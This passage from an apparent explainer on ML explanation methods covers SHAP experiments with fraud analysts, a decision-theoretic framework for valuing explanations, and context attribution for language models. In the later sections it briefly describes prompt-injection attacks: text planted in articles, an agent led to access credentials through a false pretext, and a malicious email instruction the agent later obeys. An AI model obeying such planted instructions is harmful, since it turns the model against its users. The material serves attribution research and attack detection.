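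The experiments do conflict on the effect of the score itself, which reduced accuracy in the first and raised it in the second. The fraud rate alone doesn't seem to explain this, because the recalculated accuracy in the first experiment is still lower with the score (72%) than without it (77%). The analysts may have behaved differently when half the purchases were fraudulent, or learned to use the score during the first experiment. Several features of the design changed at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

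The second experiment also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, the 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' losses extend about 2 percentage points either side of the average for both SHAP and the score alone, so explanations could have saved a point or two of revenue without the experiment detecting it. Random forests trained in the same study to take the analysts' place did not do significantly better with explanations either. Three people also can't represent fraud analysts in general, although these three were all that the partner organisation had.

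A larger but more artificial experiment puts a tighter limit on how much explanations help. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 students to judge whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than \$50,000 a year. The students judged ten cases using the people's details and the model's confidence, then judged the same cases again with SHAP scores added. Their accuracy was 59% without the scores and 61% with them, and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more. The explanations did affect some students' reasoning, since they adjusted the model's confidence up or down when they found the SHAP scores counterintuitive.

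### What an ideal reasoner learns from an explanation

A SHAP explanation in one sense tells an analyst nothing new if they can already see the purchase and its score, because a computer calculated the explanation from those two. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, revised 2026) presents a way to measure the value of explanations based on this observation.

They describe a decision by its possible actions $a$, the possible states of the world $s$, the probability of each state, and a utility function $u(a, s)$ that scores each action in each state. For the analyst, the actions are to approve or decline, the states are legitimate and fraudulent, and the utility could be the retailer's revenue. Before acting, she sees some information $V$. An ideal reasoner knows how likely each state is given any value of $V$ and always picks the best action, so she achieves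 an expected utility of

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{V}\Bigl[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a, s) \mid V\bigr]\Bigr].$$

With no information about the particular case, the best she can do is to take the same action every time, which gives

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

The difference $R_V - R_\varnothing$ is the value of the information.

Now let $X$ be the features, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from them. Once the reasoner knows that $X = x$ and $\hat{Y} = \hat{y}$, only one value of $Z$ is possible. Learning it can't change the probability of any state:

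$$p(s \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = p(s \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

The best action and its expected utility therefore stay the same. Since this is true for every case, $R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$. The proof applies to any method that computes its scores in this way, whichever axioms it satisfies. By the same argument, the prediction does not improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has all the model's inputs.

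The ideal reasoner has no use for a model because she already knows exactly how every combination of features relates to fraud. Real analysts don't know this, so a score can save them time. An explanation can also help them if it is easier to use than the raw data, or if it helps them recognise when the prediction is probably wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that this requires some knowledge of the subject. An analyst who has no idea how shipping addresses relate to fraud has no grounds for accepting or rejecting an explanation that highlights one.

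### Three values in a decision about a biopsy

The framework distinguishes how much a decision could improve in theory, how much of that improvement a person is missing, and how much an explanation actually helps. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. They give a biopsy a utility of 1 if it finds disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, and give no biopsy a fixed utility of 0.5. The expected utility of a biopsy is therefore the probability of disease, so the doctor should order one if that probability is above 0.5.

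Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should order no biopsies, for an average utility of 0.50. Suppose also that X-rays divide the patients into two groups of 50, with 35 cases of disease in the first group and 5 in the second. An ideal reasoner orders biopsies for everyone in the first group only, for an average utility of $(35 + 50 \times 0.5)/100 = 0.60$.

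A real doctor misreads some X-rays and orders biopsies for 40 patients in the first group and 10 in the second. If her mistakes are unrelated to who is ill, we would expect her to find 29 cases and score 0.54. With a heat map, she orders biopsies for 45 in the first group and 5 in the second, finds 32 cases and scores 0.57.

| Value | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | What an ideal reasoner achieves with the features, minus what she achieves without information | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
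| Human-complementary | What an ideal reasoner achieves with the features, minus what she achieves knowing only the person's unaided decisions | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioural | What the person achieves with the explanation, minus what the person achieves without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

With the heat map, the doctor makes half of the improvement that was still possible. The theoretic value depends only on the decision and the features, so researchers can calculate it before they choose an explanation method. If the X-rays hardly distinguished sick patients from healthy ones, no heat map of them could help much, and researchers would have little reason to recruit doctors to test one.

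Guo and colleagues applied these definitions to real chest X-rays, using blood tests to determine which patients had a heart problem. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what one could achieve with no information. They also calculated what an ideal reasoner could achieve with an explanation but no X-ray. All four types of explanation were worth far less than 0.12 by themselves, and LIME and SHAP scores were worth less than similar cases from the data.

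The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the unaided decisions captured almost none of the available value. However, the researchers generated these decisions by applying a simple rule to radiology reports, so the result shows how to do the calculation but is not evidence about doctors.

The calculation is also difficult in practice because no two X-rays are identical, so an ideal reasoner who had memorised the dataset would appear to know every patient's diagnosis. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the results hold on data they set aside. This makes the estimates more realistic, but they depend on how the cases are grouped, and a person who sees the whole image could in principle beat the supposedly ideal score.

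### When nobody knows the utility

The framework's most obvious weakness is that it relies on utilities someone has to choose, such as the arbitrary 0.5 for doing no biopsy. Doctors, patients and hospitals may disagree about how bad a missed diagnosis is, and the same doctor may worry more about missing a disease in a young patient than in an old one. If nobody can state the utility, it's hard to see how anyone can calculate the value of an explanation.

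Guo and colleagues answer that one can do the calculation for many utilities at once. When there are two states and two actions, a threshold describes the choice. It is the probability at which the person switches from one action to the other. In the biopsy example, the threshold equals the utility of doing no biopsy. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the value of the information at every threshold and reporting the lowest value. They also use a theorem to compare two kinds of information. If one is at least as valuable as the other at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for any decision that depends on the same state.

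In the biopsy example, the X-rays are worth between 0.05 and 0.15 for any threshold from 0.2 to 0.6, so people who choose different thresholds in that range can still agree that the X-rays are useful. But the X-rays are worth nothing if the threshold is below 0.1, where the doctor should order a biopsy for everyone, or above 0.7, where she should order none. The lowest value over all thresholds is therefore zero, as it would be for almost any imperfect source of information. Someone still has to say which thresholds are reasonable, though that is much easier than agreeing on an exact utility.

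In the fraud experiment, the analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that their goals depend on the client and the time of year, and the costs in the revenue formula were partly guesses. The researchers therefore recalculated the losses with other plausible values, including a cost for approved frauds of one to six times the price. No combination produced a significant difference between the arms, so the uncertain costs did not determine the result.

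The framework is harder to apply when a developer explores a model without knowing what she is looking for. It requires a definite state to compare her conclusion with, and she may have no way to specify one in advance.

### Fake reviews and film-style sentiment

Researchers have most often tested explanations by having people judge short texts, and Guo and colleagues reanalysed two such experiments with opposite results. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In the other, they sorted beer and book reviews into positive and negative, as the classifiers in earlier sections did with film reviews.

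The hotel experiment comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Without help, crowd workers were right only 51% of the time, while a linear classifier was right 87% of the time. Workers who saw the classifier's answer reached 61.9%, and those who also saw a heat map of the important words reached 72.5%. In the reanalysis, the heat map raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), but a heat map that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

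The real heat maps marked the ten words in each review with the largest absolute weights in the classifier, although Guo and colleagues call them LIME explanations. The workers therefore saw which words the model weighted most heavily, with no error from an attribution method, yet most of the benefit still didn't depend on highlighting the right words.

Much of the gain probably came from workers trusting the classifier more. It was far more accurate than they were, so anything that led them to follow it more often would make them more accurate. They followed it 78.7% of the time with the real heat map and 73.4% with the random one, both significantly more often than when they saw only its answer. Workers who saw no heat map but were told that the classifier was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than those with the real heat map. Workers also trusted the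 classifier more when told, falsely, that it was only 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy.

The same increase in trust doesn't help when the model is no better than the person. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the model was about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the model's help, but explanations didn't add to the improvement, because they made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the reanalysis of the beer and book reviews, the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Even explanations written by experts had an effect of 0.00 on both datasets.

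The framework offers a reason for the difference. In the hotel experiment, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and the real heat maps contained information that those decisions lacked. In the other experiment, nearly all the explanations contained almost no information about the sentiment beyond what people's own decisions already revealed. Guo and colleagues say researchers could have predicted the failure by first testing a few people without explanations. This is useful advice, but they knew the results of both studies when they did the analysis. The information in an explanation also can't account for most of the benefit of random highlighting, which seems to have worked by increasing trust in a good classifier.

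Their remaining example is an audit, in which the judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, has to decide whether another language model was trained on toxic comments. The judge sees text generated by the audited model, with descriptions of up to five features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could use. The judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and it rose by 0.02 with three and 0.04 with five. This suggests that the judge failed to use most of the information, but nobody has shown that human auditors would have the same difficulty.

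### Explanations across a hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is a single comparison, and one experiment can supply several. Of the 370, 142 (38%) came from conditions with an explanation. Guo and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as wider evidence that explanations rarely improve decisions, but they wrongly describe it as covering 370 studies and say that about half provided explanations.

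The correction leaves much less evidence but doesn't change the finding. People with AI help outperformed people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when they had an explanation and by 0.65 when they didn't. This difference is negligible, since the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 0.1 either side of each figure. Explanations also didn't help people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide a task.

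This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or models, which could hide a real benefit. The analysis also groups all kinds of explanation together, so it may average a useful kind with a harmful one. Its clearest result is that people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, which is the judgment explanations are supposed to improve.

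By contrast, a newer analysis found that people gained more from AI help when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. They treat the finding as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and those characteristics overlap across studies. The finding probably has little bearing on SHAP or LIME, because generative AI can explain an answer in sentences, which may tell people facts and arguments they didn't know, whereas an attribution only scores the features they already have.

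## Tracing a language model's output to parts of its input

When a language model answers a question from documents, its explanation of the answer may leave out the passage that led to it. An attribution method can look for that passage by treating each sentence or document as a feature. Users often want to know what the model would have written without a passage, and deleting one is easy. Attribution suits this question better than the loan applicant's question about a small change in her savings, because a sentence's score can directly estimate the effect of removing it.

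*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution, where the context is the material the model receives along with the question. The paper distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it, and its method, also called ContextCite, looks for the causes. If the model misreads a sentence and gives the wrong date, that sentence caused the answer but doesn't support it. If the model already knew the right date from its training, a sentence that states the date supports the answer but may have had no effect on it.

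### Removing random sentences

ContextCite divides the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and makes $n$ altered copies of it. Each copy keeps every source with probability 1/2. A vector $v$ of ones and zeros records which sources remain. For each copy, the method calculates the probability $f(v)$ that the model would give its original answer, then converts this to

$$g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)},$$

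because a probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, while the predictions of a linear model can. It then chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|.$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores. This works with few copies because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ sources matter, the number of copies needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

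ContextCite is essentially LIME with sentences as features, except that it doesn't give more weight to copies of the input with small changes. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with KernelSHAP, ContextCite found sentences with more influence on the output, especially when the methods used few copies.

ContextCite's scores don't satisfy completeness. Suppose that three sentences together raise $g$ by 7, but any two of them alone have no effect. Without the penalty, each sentence gets a weight of 1.75, for a total of 5.25, while Shapley values would give each about 2.33, for a total of 7. This hardly matters to someone looking for the sentences behind an answer, because they don't need to divide up the probability exactly.

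### An example with three sources

Suppose a model is given sentences A, B and C and answers a question about a bridge. C is irrelevant, but A and B could be related in three ways. They might supply separate parts of the answer, such as the year the bridge opened and its cost. They might both state the year. Or the model might need to combine them, because A names the mayor who opened the bridge and B gives the only year she was in office. The table shows possible values of $g$, where 3 corresponds to a probability of 95%, $-0.5$ to 38% and $-4$ to 2%.

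| | Separate facts | Same fact twice | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A and B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep only one of them | −0.5 | 3 | −4 |
| Keep neither | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Linear weights of A, B and C | 3.5, 3.5, 0 | 3.5, 3.5, 0 | 3.5, 3.5, 0 |
| Share of variation explained | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Drop when only A is removed | 3.5 | 0 | 7 |

The linear weights, calculated here without the penalty, are the same in all three cases, as are the Shapley values. They predict that removing A will lower $g$ by 3.5, which is right only for separate facts. Leave-one-out attribution, which removes each source by itself, distinguishes the cases. But it gives both A and B a score of zero when they state the same fact, which could lead a user to think the answer didn't come from the documents.

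Users can test linearity by setting aside some altered contexts and checking whether the weights predict the results, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend. Their usual measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, which is 1 for the separate facts and 0.82 in the other two cases. A user might reasonably consider 0.82 a good fit, even though the prediction for removing A alone is badly wrong.

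### How linear the models are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's weights generally predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences well, both for question answering and for news summaries. In the example with 98 sentences, two accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words, probably because an answer depends on more of them and their meanings depend on one another.

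Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, measured the fit by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_v (\hat{g}(v) - g(v))^2}{\sum_v (g(v) - \bar{g})^2},$$

where $g$ now stands for whatever output they wanted to explain, $\hat{g}$ is the prediction and $\bar{g}$ the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Their method adds interactions between sources to the linear terms. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", for instance, it finds the combined effect of "never" and "fails", whereas a method without interactions credits each word with positive sentiment. SPEX predicted the output up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each source a single score.

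The extra terms require a lot of computation. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 sources. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this tenfold by first training decision trees to imitate the model. As runs were added, the fit of a sparse linear model levelled off, while ProxySPEX kept improving and was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average. Too few runs therefore can't fully explain the linear model's remaining error. At its largest setting, ProxySPEX still uses about 5,300 runs for 100 sources, compared with ContextCite's 32.

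Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because the earlier work had found its $R^2$ to be below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. SHAP has the strongest axioms of these methods, but those axioms don't require its scores to predict the effect of removing about half of the input. Shapley's weighting gives far more influence to contexts that keep almost all or almost none of the input. With hundreds of sources, errors in estimating the values probably also contributed to the low $R^2$.

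Interactions can suggest why a model made a mistake. GPT-4o mini usually failed a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley", while SPEX found that the combination of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" hurt the model's performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, though Kang and colleagues did not test that explanation by changing the words.

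A long list of interactions is also harder to read than one score per sentence. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations used to check SPEX were simple lists, so they can show whether SPEX found the right sentences but not whether it combined them correctly.

### Checking answers, shortening contexts and finding planted text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three tasks. In the first, Llama-3-8B judged whether its own answers were correct, given either the whole context or only the highest-scoring sources. It told right answers from wrong ones substantially better with only those sources, on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets.

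In the second, the model answered each question again when given only the highest-scoring sources, and its answers improved on both datasets. ContextCite had selected those sources for their influence on the original answer, which could have been wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes finds the right passage but misreads it because of distracting material elsewhere. Shortening the context can't help if the model relied on the wrong passage. The experiment compared the selected sources only with the full context, so a simpler way of choosing them might have worked as well.

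The third task was to find text that an attacker had planted in an article to control the model's response.

| Planted text | Model | Cases | Ranked first by ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| Characters optimised to make the model refuse | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
| Optimised text wrapped around an instruction | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 95% is about right for all the cases together but too high for the first two attacks. The task is fairly easy for a linear method, because a successful attack lets one source largely determine the output. One apparent error may have been correct. ContextCite attributed a refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model also refused to summarise that article when it contained no planted text.

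### Cheaper methods

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using the model's attention weights. Simply averaging these weights is unreliable, so the paper's method, AT2, learns how much each attention head, the part of the model that produces the weights, should count. Training takes as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, or 32 runs for each of 2,000 answers. After that, attributing a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

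AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a linear model fitted to many altered contexts. It also did better than a linear model with 32 runs at shortening contexts for 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages. Averaged attention was worse on both tests. The automatic score indicated usefulness reasonably well here, unlike the deletion score for heat maps, probably because shortening a context also involves removing parts of it.

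In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to removing one sentence at a time, but measured how much the model's whole distribution of predictions shifted at each word of the answer. Their method's accuracy in picking a sentence that annotators had marked as necessary was about 10.7% higher on average than that of earlier methods. They report that it was up to three times faster, but it needs one run per sentence. Contexts in one of their datasets average 94 sentences, which requires about three times as many runs as ContextCite when ContextCite is set to use 32. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out with techniques such as using a smaller model to narrow down the sources.

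Li and colleagues' result isn't directly comparable with ContextCite's own tests, because annotators mark the sentences that support an answer, which may not be the ones the model used. Li and colleagues' questions also favour leave-one-out, because many require several facts together and removing any one of them can have a large effect, as in the last column of the bridge example. *Cited but Unused* (2026) lists other successors, including SelfCite, which rewards a model for citing passages that are necessary and sufficient for its answer.

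### Documents that repeat themselves

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that such repetition is common in long documents. For 19.5% of the questions in its main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location annotators had marked. In financial reports, this was true of 14 out of 26 questions.

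They ran ContextCite on passages from such documents, with 128 altered contexts for each question. The marked passage had an average rank of 2.7 when its fact appeared nowhere else, but 13.0 when there was a copy. With copies present, it also received only about a third of its usual score. All the copies together received about as much as a single passage without copies, so the method divided the credit among them.

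Leave-one-out would have been even more misleading. When Yuan and colleagues hid only the marked location, 76% to 94% of initially correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they hid every copy, only 20% to 53% did. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four models, fell from 94% to 53%. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only 25 to 32 initially correct answers, but the drop was large for all four.

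One remedy is to treat the copies as a single source. In the bridge example, a combined source for A and B would get a weight of 7, and the linear model would fit perfectly. On each of three models, hiding the copies that Yuan and colleagues' program found had 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies the researchers had marked. But hiding copies can't reveal which one the model read, because the model would give the same answer with either one hidden.

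Shapley values have this problem too. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the usual assumption of independence is unrealistic for documents retrieved to answer the same question, because they are likely to overlap.

### Attributing an agent's actions to earlier steps

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by searching files and sending emails. Its input at each step includes its own earlier output, which complicates attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so ContextCite may find no source for it in the documents, even though the first sentence came from them.

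*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories, which are records of an agent's instructions, actions and results. Each ends in a behaviour to explain: an action that advances the user's task, an unsafe action or a refusal. A language model marked one earlier step as the primary cause. For some unsafe actions, it also marked an attack chain, the steps that spread an attacker's influence, and an execution chain, the steps that carried out the harmful action. The validation procedure checks the order of the steps automatically, then uses a language model to review their meaning. The paper says that people also reviewed the annotations.

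The benchmark's first task is to rank the primary cause above every other earlier step. The researchers tested leave-one-out and an incremental method, which reveals the trajectory one step at a time and records how much each raises the probability of the final behaviour. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the accuracy of always choosing the step just before the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always the previous step |
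|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% | 35.6% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% | 50.1% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% | 37.9% |

Overall, the incremental method did slightly worse than always choosing the previous step. Leave-one-out did better, but mostly on the easy cases, where the cause came immediately before the behaviour. It was right 92% of the time in those cases. When the cause came earlier, it was right 30% of the time, and the incremental method was right 32% of the time. The best method also depended on the kind of behaviour, so a developer would need to know which kind she was explaining before choosing a method.

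The second task is to recover the other steps in the chain. On average, leave-one-out placed 77% of the execution chain among its top three steps, but only 23% of the attack chain. The incremental method found 42% of the execution chain and 37% of the attack chain. Leave-one-out is therefore fairly good at showing how an agent carried out a harmful action, but poor at showing how an attacker led the agent to take it.

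The annotations are a doubtful ground truth for causes. An annotator can judge which step would make a behaviour reasonable, but the agent may have responded to something else. Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have other plausible explanations, yet they require every trajectory to have exactly one primary cause. In one example, a user builds up a false pretext over several turns and then gives an instruction that leads the agent to access credentials. The annotation labels the instruction as the primary cause and the pretext as part of the attack chain. If the agent would have refused without the pretext, there would be good reason to rank the pretext first, but the benchmark would mark a method wrong for doing so.

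Experiments could settle some of these disputes, but deleting a step from a finished record isn't enough. Suppose an agent reads a malicious instruction in an email, copies it into its notes and later obeys the notes. Deleting the email while keeping the notes may not change the action, and leave-one-out would then give the email a low score. To find out whether the email caused the action, the developer would have to remove the email and rerun the agent from that point.
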